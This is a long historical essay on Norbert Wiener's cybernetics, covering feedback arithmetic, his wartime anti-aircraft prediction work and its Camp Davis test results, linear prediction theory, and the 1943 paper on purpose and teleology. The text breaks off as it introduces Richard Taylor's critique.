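# Wiener's Cybernetics: Why a General Theory of Purposeful Systems Did Not Become a Lasting Discipline

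## What was cybernetics, and what did it promise?

Cybernetics was a scientific movement that began in the 1940s and tried to explain goal-directed behaviour in machines, animals and societies with a single theory of feedback and communication. Its leader was Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who gave the movement its name and programme in *Cybernetics: or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine* (1948, second edition 1961). Wiener held that control and communication form one subject, and that the important thing about a system is how messages move through it, whether they travel along wires, rods or nerves.

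### The claim and the name

The idea grew out of Wiener's work with the engineer Julian Bigelow on anti-aircraft prediction during the Second World War. They concluded that control engineering and communication engineering were inseparable because both deal with messages. Wiener gives the example of a railway signalman, who pulls a lever to send a switch the message to move. The switch may have frozen, so to control the line safely he also needs a message back, from an indicator in the tower that shows the switch's actual position.

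Wiener also complained that mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and neurophysiologists had studied some of the same subjects and given every notion a separate name. He said that some important work had been done three or four times over, while other work was delayed because researchers lacked results that a neighbouring field already regarded as classical. In the summer of 1947 Wiener's circle chose the word "cybernetics", from the Greek for steersman, to cover the whole field. "Governor" comes from the same Greek word by way of Latin, so the choice also honoured the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, whose 1868 article on steam-engine governors Wiener regarded as the first significant paper on feedback.

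L. A. MacColl (1950), in a review titled *Cybernetics*, sorted the new field into three themes: feedback control, the recovery of signals from noise, and the nature and efficient coding of information. MacColl, whose textbook on servomechanisms Wiener had used, pointed out that the theory of linear feedback needs only the classical mathematics of differential equations and analytic functions. Much of what was new was the range of things Wiener proposed to apply it to.

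### A control loop in numbers

Feedback means returning a system's output, or its distance from a goal, to the system as input. Wiener's everyday example is picking up a pencil. Few people know which muscles this requires, but the nervous system continually receives information about how far the hand is from grasping the pencil and adjusts the movement to reduce that distance. This is negative feedback, which shrinks the gap between a system and its goal. Positive feedback widens the gap, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl.

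A servomechanism is a machine that uses negative feedback to follow a target or hold a setting. Such machines are much older than the theory. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, starts with a water clock that Ktesibios of Alexandria built in the third century BC, in which a float kept the water at a constant level. James Watt's governor of 1788 regulated the speed of steam engines with two spinning balls that flew outward as the engine sped up, closing the steam valve.

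The benefit is easy to calculate. Take a room with a heater of adjustable output. (An ordinary thermostat only switches on and off, which makes the arithmetic messier.) Somebody props a window open, and with no extra heating the room would settle 10 degrees below its setting. Let the controller add 9 degrees' worth of heating for every degree by which the room still falls short. Engineers call this 9 the loop gain, the amount of correction that comes back around the loop per unit of error. If *e* is the error that remains once the room has settled, then the window takes away 10 degrees, the heater gives back 9*e*, and the shortfall is *e* itself:

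*e* = 10 − 9*e*, so *e* = 10/(1 + 9) = 1 degree.

The room ends up one degree cold. A loop of this type never removes the error completely, since the heater does extra work only while some error remains. A gain of 99 would cut the error to a tenth of a degree. In Wiener's general form, a motor multiplies its input by *A*, and a feedback path subtracts λ times the motor's output from the original input *X*. The motor then receives *X*/(1 + λ*A*), where λ*A* is the loop gain. VisSim's *Proportional action analysed*, a control tutorial, derives the same factor for the steady effect of a disturbance on a simple process, and shows that the process also responds faster by that factor.

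Feedback also makes a system less sensitive to changes in its own parts. If the heater ages and the loop gain drops from 9 to 8, the error rises only from 1 degree to about 1.1. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, used this property in 1927 for undersea telephone amplifiers, whose vacuum tubes weakened year by year. He built in far more amplification than the line needed and used negative feedback to remove most of it, so the overall amplification hardly changed as the tubes wore out.

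So far the arithmetic leaves out time, and it is delay that makes feedback dangerous. Wiener describes a ship's steering engine whose correction is too brusque. The rudder overshoots, the correction in the other direction overshoots further, and the mechanism goes into a wild oscillation that engineers call hunting. A simple rule reproduces this. Let a controller measure the error, apply a correction equal to *K* times that error, wait for the correction to take full effect, and measure again. Then

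next error = (1 − *K*) × error.

Starting from an error of 8:

| *K* | Error at successive steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | settles |
| 1.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1, 0.5 | overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 8, −8, 8, −8, 8 | oscillates for ever |
| 2.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27, 40.5 | oscillation grows |

This *K* differs from the loop gain of the heated room, where the correction followed the current temperature continuously. The gain at which a loop becomes unstable depends on its lags. In Wiener's analysis, a loop with a single simple lag is stable at any gain. With three equal lags in series (say, heater to radiator, radiator to air, and air to thermometer), his derivation puts the limit at 8, although the second edition prints the reciprocal, 1/8. The gain of 9 that held the first room to within a degree would therefore make the temperature of a room with these three lags swing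 more and more widely. If the system repeats its input after a fixed delay, the limit falls to 1. Zywno's university textbook *Introduction to Control Systems* describes the same trade-off today. High gain keeps the steady error small but increases oscillation, wears equipment and can make the system unstable.

### From machines to bodies

Wiener's first evidence that the theory applied beyond engineering came from hunting, in which a system overshoots its target and oscillates. He and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether there was any illness in which patients did this uncontrollably when attempting a voluntary act. Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, which often accompanies injury to the cerebellum. When such a patient reaches for a cigarette, his hand swings back and forth past it. In tabes dorsalis, a late effect of syphilis, the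 problem is too little feedback. The patient loses the sense of where his limbs are and has to watch his legs in order to walk.

This was a good guess, but similar symptoms are weak evidence for a shared mechanism. Wiener and Rosenblueth went on to test it quantitatively. In Mexico in 1946 they attached a cat's thigh muscle to a lever and loaded it until a tap set off clonus, a rhythmic series of contractions. They then measured how single nerve pulses travelled from muscle to spinal cord and back, and calculated the rate of contraction using the method servo engineers used to find the frequency of hunting. The calculation gave about 13.9 contractions per second. The observed rates ran from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent. It is respectable, though the circuit behaved like a linear one only after the two men replaced the number of nerve impulses with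 its logarithm. Wiener added that they were still repeating the work in 1947, and that it might refute the idea instead of confirming it.

The other link to biology was homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps internal quantities such as temperature within limits. Walter Cannon, the Harvard physiologist with whom Rosenblueth had worked, had described it at length in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932). Wiener noted that in the higher animals a change of half a degree centigrade in body temperature is generally a sign of illness, and a permanent change of five degrees is hardly compatible with life. He compared the body to a chemical plant full of thermostats and governors. These act more slowly than the loops that guide a hand, because many of their signals travel by hormone or by slow nerve fibre. Although Wiener offered a calculation for clonus, he gave no equations for any of these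 processes and left the details to physiologists.

To treat an amplifier and an animal alike, an investigator also needs a way to study a system without opening it. Engineers call a system a black box when they study it only through the relation of its inputs to its outputs. In the 1961 preface, Wiener described a way to analyse one. The investigator feeds the same random noise into the black box and into a set of "white boxes", which are circuits of known structure. For each white box, the investigator averages the product of its output and the black box's output to find its weight. Together, the weighted white boxes behave like the black box, though Wiener observed that the two may be built quite differently inside.

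### What Wiener hoped to build

Wiener wanted a new way of organising research as well as a theory. For years he and Rosenblueth had dreamed of an "institution of independent scientists" who would work together in the neglected areas between established fields, without a powerful executive over them. Each would be a specialist with sound training in his neighbours' subjects. A mathematician would understand physiological experiments well enough to criticise them and suggest others, even if he could not run one himself. A physiologist who could not prove a theorem would still see what it meant for physiology and be able to tell the mathematician what to look for.

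They obtained a smaller arrangement. With support from the Rockefeller Foundation, they agreed on a five-year plan under which Wiener would spend six months of every other year at the National Institute of Cardiology in Mexico City, and Rosenblueth would spend six months of each year between at MIT. The plan included devising a training course for newcomers that would combine mathematics, physics and engineering with biology, psychology and medicine. Wiener called this a "very difficult problem", and the book contains no curriculum.

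Wiener's practical hopes were more definite. He proposed artificial legs with pressure gauges in the joints and sole to restore some of the sensation lost to amputation. He expected automatic factories, and warned that they would devalue routine mental work much as steam power had devalued the human arm. He was more cautious than his followers about applying the theory to society. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to use it on social and economic problems. He agreed that communication and feedback hold societies together, but he doubted that the data would support much mathematics. Good statistics need long runs of data under constant conditions, so there is little use, for example, in pooling steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process. His promise was therefore narrower than the one the public came to associate with cybernetics. In 1947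 he wrote that there was only "a very slight hope" that a better understanding of man and society might outweigh the concentration of power the new machines would bring.

### Reception and afterlife

*Cybernetics* sold surprisingly well for a book with pages of contour diagrams and integral equations. Karl Stephan's review *The Cybernetics Moment, Or Why We Call Our Age the Information Age* cites a figure of more than 22,000 copies by the end of 1949 from Ronald Kline's 2015 history of the same name. Kline suspects that many buyers never read theirs. Specialists admired the book with reservations. MacColl thought that Wiener had struck "a rich mine", but complained that he had no clear idea of who his readers were, that the chapter on information was almost unintelligible, and that the proofreading was terrible. *Cybernetics or control and communication in the animal and the machine*, a 1949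 review by John von Neumann, called the book a "first, daring attack" on what might become a great subject. Von Neumann was a mathematician and computer pioneer who had organised an early meeting on the subject with Wiener. He expected several specialists to find feedback overemphasised, but excused the exaggeration because it was fresh. He also warned that such general claims invite misinterpretation. He was right, and the word soon appeared in titles such as *Psycho-Cybernetics* and *The Cybernetic ESP Breakthrough*, as American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago* (1998) recounts.

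The main events took place over about thirty-five years. In 1940 Wiener began working on the design of computing machines, and soon afterwards on the control of anti-aircraft fire. In 1943 he, Rosenblueth and Bigelow published a paper that defined purpose through negative feedback, and Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a logical model of networks of nerve cells. Engineers, physiologists and mathematicians met at Princeton in the winter of 1943–44, and from 1946 to 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation paid for a series of conferences that brought in psychologists and anthropologists. Wiener's book came out in 1948, the same year as the paper in which Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories founded information theory. A Dartmouth College workshop launched artificial intelligence under its own name in 1956, around the time the Soviet authorities were dropping their early suspicion of cybernetics.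 Wiener died in 1964, the year his American followers founded the American Society for Cybernetics. The Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois, the main centre of the movement's later phase, closed in the mid-1970s.

The ideas of cybernetics became familiar to engineers, but no common discipline formed around them, with shared problems, standard methods, training programmes and posts of its own. By 1961 Wiener was calling cybernetics "an existing science", and his chief worry was that engineers now knew its ideas so well that the book might seem "trite and commonplace". Engineers went on developing feedback control and information theory but, according to Stephan, largely stopped using the word "cybernetics" after the 1950s. By the 1980s most of the early participants had died or gone back to the fields they came from. The name survived in a few societies and journals,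 and above all in second-order cybernetics, the branch that includes the observer in the system being described. Stephan characterises this branch as more qualitative than the mathematical theory Wiener had meant by the term.

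## Did Wiener's wartime prediction theory work?

Wiener's prediction theory was a mathematical success, but it did not improve anti-aircraft fire. Between December 1940 and January 1943, Wiener and Bigelow tried to design a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. Wiener's own tests showed that guns using the device would hit the target no more often than guns using a far simpler method. Statisticians still use the theory. The work also encouraged the two men to think of pilots and gunners as servomechanisms, an idea that became a starting point for cybernetics.

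### The aiming problem

A heavy anti-aircraft shell took about 20 seconds to reach a bomber at long range. An aircraft flying at 100 yards a second, a little over 200 miles an hour, covers 2,000 yards in that time, so the gunners had to aim more than a mile ahead of it. In his final report on the project, *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) counted a burst within 40 yards as a hit. For a hit, the gunners had to know the aircraft's speed to within 2 yards a second, and the aircraft had to hold its course. If it began to turn as the shell left the gun, a bank of about one degree would produce a sideways acceleration of one-fiftieth of gravity, enough to carry it 40 yards from the predicted point.

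The simplest method was to draw a straight line through two observed positions and extend it. Engineers called the earlier position the memory point, and the hard part was choosing how far back to put it. Suppose each observation has an independent error of about 10 yards. If the two positions are one second apart, a 20-second forecast multiplies the difference between them by 20, and the typical error grows to 290 yards. If they are ten seconds apart, the typical error is only about 36 yards. But a line drawn over ten seconds reflects the aircraft's average motion over that time, so the forecast responds late to a turn.

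Masani (1990), in *Bigelow and Anti-Aircraft Fire Control, 1940–1945*, traces the project to a suggestion Wiener made to servo engineers at MIT in early November 1940. Within a month he had a contract from the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), which directed much of American military research. His first idea was a circuit that approximated a pure shift forward in time. He tried it on MIT's differential analyser, a mechanical computer, and it predicted straight flight well but overshot enormously wherever the path turned a corner. Adding stages to the circuit made the overshoot worse, and with fewer stages it hardly predicted at all. Wiener concluded that every predictor has to balance accuracy on smooth paths against stability on rough ones, and he looked for a way to calculate the best compromise.

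### The best linear predictor

Wiener took a statistical approach, looking for the formula that would have had the smallest average error on aircraft tracks already recorded, rather than assuming that an aircraft follows some geometrical curve.

Wiener's method requires the tracks to have stable statistics. A time series, or sequence of measurements in order of time, is stationary in the sense needed here if its average stays constant and the relation between two values depends only on the interval between them. An aircraft's position is not stationary, since the aircraft keeps moving away. Its displacement from one second to the next may be roughly stationary, and Wiener worked with those displacements.

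Let *x*(*t*) be a stationary series with its average subtracted. The autocovariance at lag *h*, γ(*h*), is the average of the product *x*(*t*)·*x*(*t* + *h*), and γ(0) is the variance of the series. Dividing by the variance gives the autocorrelation, ρ(*h*) = γ(*h*)/γ(0), which is close to 1 if values *h* seconds apart tend to move together and 0 if they have no linear relation. The spectrum contains the same information in another form. It shows how much of the variance comes from slow oscillations and how much from fast ones.

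The task is to predict the value *L* seconds ahead from the present value and the last *n* values, using a weighted sum:

prediction = *w*₀*x*(*t*) + *w*₁*x*(*t* − 1) + … + *w*ₙ*x*(*t* − *n*).

Wiener chose the weights that minimise the mean-square error, the average of the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Multiplying out that square and averaging each term gives

*E* = γ(0) − 2 Σₖ *w*ₖγ(*L* + *k*) + Σⱼ Σₖ *w*ⱼ*w*ₖγ(*j* − *k*).

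As a function of the weights, *E* is shaped like a bowl, and at the bottom its slope in every direction is zero. Setting the derivative with respect to each weight *w*ⱼ to zero gives one equation per weight:

Σₖ *w*ₖγ(*j* − *k*) = γ(*L* + *j*), for *j* = 0, 1, …, *n*.

These are the normal equations. The left side contains the covariances of the past values with one another, and the right side contains the covariance of each past value with the future value. Anyone who has measured the autocovariances can find the weights by solving these simultaneous equations. Substituting the weights into *E* gives the smallest error that any such formula can achieve, γ(0) − Σₖ *w*ₖγ(*L* + *k*). *Linear Prediction for Time Series* (2020), a set of Carnegie Mellon lecture slides, presents the same result in matrix form as "basically" Wiener's solution.

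Shalizi (2024), in *Optimal Linear Prediction and Estimation*, stresses that this derivation assumes little. It does not require the true relationship to be linear or the data to follow a bell curve. But it gives only the best linear formula, and a non-linear one may do better. The formula also requires the covariances, which in practice means estimating them from past data and assuming that the future will resemble it.

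The aircraft tracking data also mixed the true motion with the trackers' own errors. If the errors are uncorrelated with the motion, the left side of the normal equations uses the autocovariance of the recorded track, while the right side uses that of the motion alone. Wiener used the spectrum to separate the motion from the errors. In one test flight, the spectrum dipped markedly at a period of about 13.5 seconds, so he attributed the slower oscillations to the aircraft and the faster ones to the trackers.

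The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had already solved essentially the same problem. He published a first note, *Sur l'interpolation et extrapolation des suites stationnaires*, in 1939. *Interpolation and extrapolation of stationary random sequences* (1941) then established the condition the spectrum must meet for a long enough past to allow prediction to any desired accuracy. Wiener acknowledged Kolmogorov's priority and said he had not known of the work until his own monograph was well under way.

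### How far ahead the optimum can see

A simplified example shows what the theory can and cannot do. Let *x* be an aircraft's sideways deviation from a straight course, and suppose that its autocorrelation is 0.9 at one second, 0.9² at two seconds, and so on. (The 0.9 is illustrative, not taken from flight data.) To predict *x* at *L* seconds ahead, the normal equations give the present value a weight of 0.9ᴸ and every older value a weight of zero, because the older values add nothing once the present one is known. The error variance, as a fraction of the signal's own variance, is 1 − 0.9²ᴸ.

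| Lead (seconds) | Weight on present value | Error variance | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.985 | 0.99 |

The typical error is the square root of the variance, and 1.00 is the error from always predicting zero deviation. At two seconds the best formula removes about two-fifths of that error. At 20 seconds it removes less than 1 per cent, and no other choice of weights can do better. Prediction works somewhat better if *x* is the sideways velocity instead. A forecast of position then adds up twenty one-second displacements, of which the first few are fairly predictable. The error variance after 20 seconds is 0.72 of what it would be without a forecast, so the typical error falls by only about 15 per cent.

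### A light on the wall

Before they had flight data, Wiener and Bigelow needed irregular tracks to practise on. Bigelow built an apparatus that moved a spot of light across a wall by clockwork while a person tried to follow it with a second spot. The person's control changed the second spot's speed instead of its position, and Bigelow deliberately made it feel unnatural so that nobody could follow the first spot accurately. One pen recorder drew the distance between the spots, and another drew the output of a prediction circuit that the two men had tuned with autocorrelations from earlier runs. Wiener reported "a very significant degree of prediction" but gave no figure.

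They showed the predictor to the NDRC's fire-control section in July 1942. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who supervised the project for the section, tried the controls and later recalled that it felt like having his mind read. *Datum for its Own Annihilation* (Mindell, 1996), a history of control engineering up to 1945, also quotes the section's head, the mathematician Warren Weaver, who wondered "whether this is a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

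The apparatus suggested a servomechanism because the person at the controls saw an error, moved to reduce it and responded after a delay. The delays and over-corrections gave the track a regular pattern, so a circuit could predict the next movement without any information about the person's thoughts. A pilot trying to hold a course in bumpy air and a gunner following a target are in much the same position. An engineer could then describe pilot, aircraft, gunner and gun in the same terms and analyse them as parts of one system.

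The demonstration was weaker evidence about people than it seemed, though. The predictor uses only autocorrelations, so it would work equally well on a buoy at sea if the buoy's motion had the same autocorrelations. Its success showed that human tracking errors are regular over short intervals, but it did not show whether feedback produces that regularity. Answering that question required studying how operators respond to an error.

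Other engineers were already beginning to treat the human operator as part of the control system. In May 1941 Harold Hazen of MIT wrote to Weaver that fire-control researchers should learn as much as possible about the human being as a servo. A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analysed the gunner's eye, brain, muscles and handwheel as a negative feedback loop and plotted its stability. Mindell therefore regards Wiener's merging of human and machine as an inspired statement of ideas already current among control engineers. The dates support his view, at least about the gunner.

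### Two flights at Camp Davis

In late summer 1942, the NDRC told Wiener and Bigelow to find out how real aircraft fly before building anything. They toured military sites, and the Army's anti-aircraft board at Camp Davis in North Carolina gave them the records of two test flights, courses 303 and 304.

For the December report, Wiener calculated weights from course 303 for a lead of 20 seconds, using the previous ten seconds of data. In effect, his formula took the aircraft's present position and added a weighted sum of its ten latest one-second displacements. He then applied the same weights to course 304. For comparison he used a 10-second memory point, which just doubles the displacement of the last ten seconds and adds it to the present position. These were the numbers of predictions that fell within 40 yards:

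| Course | Statistical method | 10-second memory point |
|---|---|---|
| 303 | 43 | 41 |
| 304 | 48 | 53 |

Course 303 was the easier test for the statistical method, because the weights were derived from that flight. The method was closer to the aircraft at 90 of the 134 points but gained only two hits. On course 304, where the weights were applied to new data, the memory point was closer 57 per cent of the time and scored five more hits. Wiener had said that a prediction method must work on courses other than the one used to design it, and his did not do so well enough to justify new equipment.

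Wiener tried again in January 1943, with a method that Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories had developed. Bode's original method kept the memory point fixed at the start of the track. Wiener compared it with two other versions. One kept the memory point always ten seconds back. The other was statistical and used the combined data from both flights to correct the sideways errors of the fixed-point method, this time without limiting the statistics to the last ten seconds.

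| Course | Fixed-point Bode | 10-second Bode | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 303 | 6 | 22 | 23 |
| 304 | 35 | 55 | 49 |

Over both flights, the statistical correction raised the fixed-point method's score from 41 hits to 72. But moving the memory point, which took hardly any mathematics, gave 77. The statistical method scored lower even though Wiener had drawn its statistics from the same two flights he tested it on. He also found that he could easily improve the score slightly on either flight separately, but not on both at once.

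Two flights are too few to show whether one method scores slightly more hits than the other. Predictions made a second apart tend to succeed or fail together, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of points. Wiener wrote that a proper study would need tens of courses, and probably hundreds. For flights like these, though, the tests do rule out an advantage large enough to have justified building a new predictor in the middle of a war.

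### Squared errors and hits

Wiener had designed the statistical method to minimize mean-square error, and in December its error was smaller on both courses, though only slightly on course 304. But the gunners needed hits, and it scored fewer of them in total.

Wiener had foreseen this. A gunner wants as many damaging bursts as possible, but the number of hits is hard to maximise mathematically, whereas minimising squared error leads to linear equations. However, squared error is a distorted measure of success. Wiener pointed out that a shell bursting 100 yards from an aircraft is as wasted as one bursting a mile away, although its squared error is hundreds of times smaller. Similarly, reducing a 20-yard miss to 15 yards lowers the mean squared error but gains nothing, since both bursts destroy the target.

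Mean-square error can rank one predictor above another that would score more hits. Suppose one predictor misses by 60 yards on each of ten shots, and another misses by 10 yards on nine shots and by 300 on the tenth. Their mean-square errors are 3,600 and 9,090 square yards, so the first ranks higher. But if a shell's burst reaches targets within 40 yards, the first scores no hits and the second scores nine.

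The NDRC's fire-control division added a footnote saying Wiener had put this too strongly. It cited a calculation for the British 3.7-inch gun in which, when aiming errors were large, about a fifth of the rounds that did vital damage burst more than 400 feet away. The 40-yard limit was therefore a convention too, and a different limit might have shifted the scores a little. Wiener knew of no better criterion he could handle mathematically. He thought the remedy was to keep squared errors but discard the parts of a flight that did not matter militarily. A few very bad predictions at the start of course 303 had probably dominated his weights.

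### Why it failed, and what worked instead

Wiener considered three causes for the negative result: poor tracking, the restriction to ten seconds of past data, and the chance that the aircraft would change its motion while the shell was in the air. He was convinced that the third mattered most, and the stylised case shows why. Once the irregular part of a flight is almost uncorrelated with its past, better mathematics can hardly improve the prediction. He was almost certain that his method would do better at much shorter leads. But short leads were used with light, rapid-firing guns, whose crews could correct their aim by watching their tracer bullets, and he doubted that such guns needed an elaborate instrument.

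From this Wiener concluded that existing equipment was already close to the best "obtainable by any imaginable apparatus". His results did not quite justify that, because he had found only the best linear formula for squared error, using very little data. A non-linear device that recognised the start of a turn and changed its weights might have done better. Mindell reports that Bigelow also had doubts, because he had seen how non-linear human operators were. By November 1942 Bigelow believed that the method had no practical application to fire control at the time. He doubted that Wiener would say so, but Wiener did, in writing, within a month.

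The NDRC ended the project in January 1943. Wiener's two contracts had cost just over $30,000, less than a third of one per cent of what the committee spent on fire control. Mindell finds it odd that the committee stopped such cheap and important work. He wonders whether Wiener's politics, his Jewishness or his dislike of secrecy counted against him, but found no documents that confirm this. The test results seem a sufficient reason to end the search for a device, though perhaps not to end all support.

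The anti-aircraft system that succeeded in 1944 combined automatic radar, proximity fuzes and an electrical gun director from Bell Laboratories. The director assumed that its target flew at a constant altitude, and it did not include the latest work on curved flight. Between 17 July and 31 August, the director helped to shoot down 1,286 German V-1 flying bombs, 55 per cent of those that the British defences destroyed. The V-1 suited the system because an autopilot kept it straight and level, and with no pilot aboard it posed little of the problem that Wiener had worked on.

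### What became of the mathematics

The division that ended the project thought the study worthwhile and correctly predicted that the general theory would find other applications. Wiener's monograph *Extrapolation, Interpolation, and Smoothing of Stationary Time Series* circulated in secret from February 1942 and was published in 1949. Its difficult mathematics and yellow cover earned it the nickname "Yellow Peril". The statistician John Tukey came across it while working on fire control in Princeton, according to *John W. Tukey's Work on Time Series and Spectrum Analysis*. IEEE's *Prediction theory* places the monograph at the start of a line of research that Rudolf Kalman later extended to non-stationary processes.

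The same equations are now used far from gunnery, for example at Carnegie Mellon to fill a gap in the long record of cherry blossom dates in Kyoto. For the year 1015 they give the 106th day of the year, in mid-April, with a standard error of 5.9 days. The dates normally vary by about 6.4 days, so using the neighbouring years reduces the uncertainty by roughly half a day. The gain is modest because the correlations are weak, as they were in the 20-second forecast. A climate historian can still use an estimate with a wide but accurately stated margin of error, whereas an anti-aircraft gunner needs a narrow one.

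### Galison's enemy pilot

*The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) discusses the best-known interpretation of the project. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, argues that the predictor created a new image of the enemy. Wartime propaganda portrayed the Japanese as subhuman, and bomber crews hardly saw the people below as individuals. Wiener's enemy, by contrast, was a cool, calculating opponent, hidden inside his aircraft and visible only through its movements. Wiener could not question the pilot, so he treated pilot and aircraft together as a black box. In Galison's account, he then described the Allied gunner the same way, and later human beings in general, until intention seemed to be no more than self-correcting motion.

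This explains why a failed gunsight inspired a theory of mind, which the mathematics alone does not. It also helps to explain why cybernetics found an audience. Galison notes that thousands of engineers and scientists came out of the war with experience of black boxes and feedback, and they understood at once what Wiener was talking about.

The technical record gives less support to the idea that Wiener was modeling an enemy pilot. Najafi and Galison describe a machine that started each run with no data and learned the habits of one particular pilot, who might be weaving from side to side. In the Camp Davis tests, Wiener instead computed fixed weights from one complete flight and applied them to another. In his January letter he set deliberate evasion aside, because at 10,000 feet or more an evading aircraft turns too much during the shell's flight for any prediction to be worthwhile. That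 left a pilot trying to fly straight and failing slightly because of his own errors and bumpy air. The circuit seemed to read the mind of an American colleague following a spot of light, not that of an enemy pilot. And Hazen had proposed studying the gunner as a servo in May 1941, so the idea need not have been applied to the enemy before it was applied to the Allied side.

The theory would in any case have failed against an enemy who changed tactics in response to successful prediction. Wiener later distinguished two kinds of opponent, which he called devils. The Augustinian devil, such as nature, is hard to understand but does not change its rules to outwit anybody, while the Manichean devil bluffs and changes strategy. The theory relied on stationary statistics, which suit only the Augustinian devil. In its introduction to the final report, the NDRC division pointed out that if gunners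 ever became deadly against aircraft flying straight, enemy pilots would stop flying straight.

Galison's argument therefore explains what the predictor came to mean to Wiener better than it describes how the predictor worked. Wiener and Bigelow had watched a circuit predict a person's movements without referring to his thoughts, and they were already developing a general definition of purpose from that experience. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their 1943 paper with Rosenblueth to this work. The paper appeared the same year the NDRC closed the project.

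## Can feedback explain purpose?

Negative feedback explains how a machine or an animal can keep correcting its course toward a goal. It does not explain what makes one outcome the goal and another a side effect, and philosophers have been looking for an explanation since a 1943 paper raised the issue. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that scientists had been too quick to give up on purpose. Teleology, or explanation by goals and ends, had a bad name because it seemed to need a "final cause" that comes later than its effect, and they proposed to keep the concept of purpose without final causes.

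### Four ways to divide behaviour

They treated any object they studied as a black box. Input is any outside event that changes the object, and output is any change the object produces in its surroundings. Behaviour is any change in the object, relative to its surroundings, that an outsider can detect. This definition covers practically everything, so they narrowed it by splitting behaviour into categories, then splitting one of those categories, and so on.

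| Split | What decides it | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active or passive | Whether the object supplies the energy of its output | A torpedo under power | A thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Purposeful or random | Whether one may interpret the behaviour as directed to a goal | A target-seeking torpedo | A roulette wheel |
| Feedback or non-feedback | Whether signals from the goal change the behaviour while it is under way | A machine steering toward a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
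| Predictive or non-predictive | Whether the object anticipates the goal's movement | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

Most of the argument depends on the second split. They defined a goal as a final condition that brings the object into a "definite correlation", spatial or temporal, with some other object or event. They denied that every machine has a purpose in this sense. A clock serves its owner's purposes and runs in an orderly way, but it is not moving toward any final condition. A gun can be used for a definite purpose, but it can be fired at random just as well. They thought a target-seeking torpedo was different because pursuing the target is intrinsic to how it works.

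In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A snake's strike does not qualify because it is over before a nerve impulse could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. Slower movements can be corrected, but they can also be overcorrected, as in purpose tremor, which makes a patient spill a glass of water while lifting it to his mouth. Because the tremor resembles hunting, the oscillation of a machine that keeps overcorrecting, the three men suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in voluntary movement. Physiologists could investigate that hypothesis, and it is the most useful part of the paper.

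Predictions differ in order, depending on how many paths one has to forecast. A cat chasing a mouse forecasts one path, running toward where the mouse is going to be. Someone throwing a stone at a moving target must forecast two, the target's and the stone's. An anti-aircraft gunner must forecast at least two, and an archer more than two. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed, without offering an experiment as support, that a rat's or a dog's nervous system cannot manage third- or fourth-order prediction and that a human's may manage much higher orders.

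The paper's discussion of causes is brief and rather obscure. The three men declared purpose entirely independent of causality, which was a stronger claim than they needed. Any feedback loop can be explained more plainly by present causes. An acoustic torpedo, for example, turns because of the sound reaching it now, not because of the collision it is heading for.

Their last claim was that the same analysis of behaviour applies to machines and organisms. They acknowledged that the two differ greatly inside. A television receiver builds its picture from a single point that scans at about 20 million steps a second, whereas a human eye has some 120 million receptors working simultaneously. But they knew of no difference in kind between the behaviour of machines and that of organisms, and Pickering regards this merging of machines, animals and humans as the founding move of cybernetics. Wiener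 tested the claim in the mid-1940s by challenging the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring to name a capacity of the brain that he could not duplicate with electronic devices. Boring listed mental functions to be reduced to circuits, and in *Mind and Mechanism* (1946) he recommended that psychologists think about robots to make their terms precise. Once a psychologist has described memory or learning as a relation between inputs and outputs, an engineer can try to build it, but the description leaves open whether the machine wants anything.

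### Vague, and twice over

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that their definition of purpose was vague, and even "operationally largely meaningless", because it rests on the words "may be interpreted". They kept it because they argued that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not just an interpretation. For example, a person who decides to drink from a glass chooses that purpose, and the muscle movements follow without being chosen separately. They may well be right, but people know this from their own experience, not from comparing inputs with outputs, and the method had excluded that kind of evidence.

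The third split also has a problem. The three men wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, and then listed a purposeful kind without feedback. Read charitably, they meant that some signal from the goal is always needed, though not necessarily during the act. This fits their example of a snake, which sees the frog before it strikes, but not their example of a machine set to hit a luminous object although it is insensitive to light. Such a machine never receives a signal from the goal, because somebody else aimed it. It is hard to see how it differs from an aimed gun, which they had just excluded.

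The definition also does not match the cases that later made cybernetics famous. It fits a torpedo, which reaches a final condition when it hits a ship, but a thermostat never reaches one because it has to keep holding a temperature for as long as it is switched on.

### The exchange with Taylor

Hardly anyone disputed the paper in print until Wiener's book had made its subject fashionable. The October issue of Philosophy of Science (1950) then carried an attack on the paper by Richard Taylor of Brown University, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder by Taylor.

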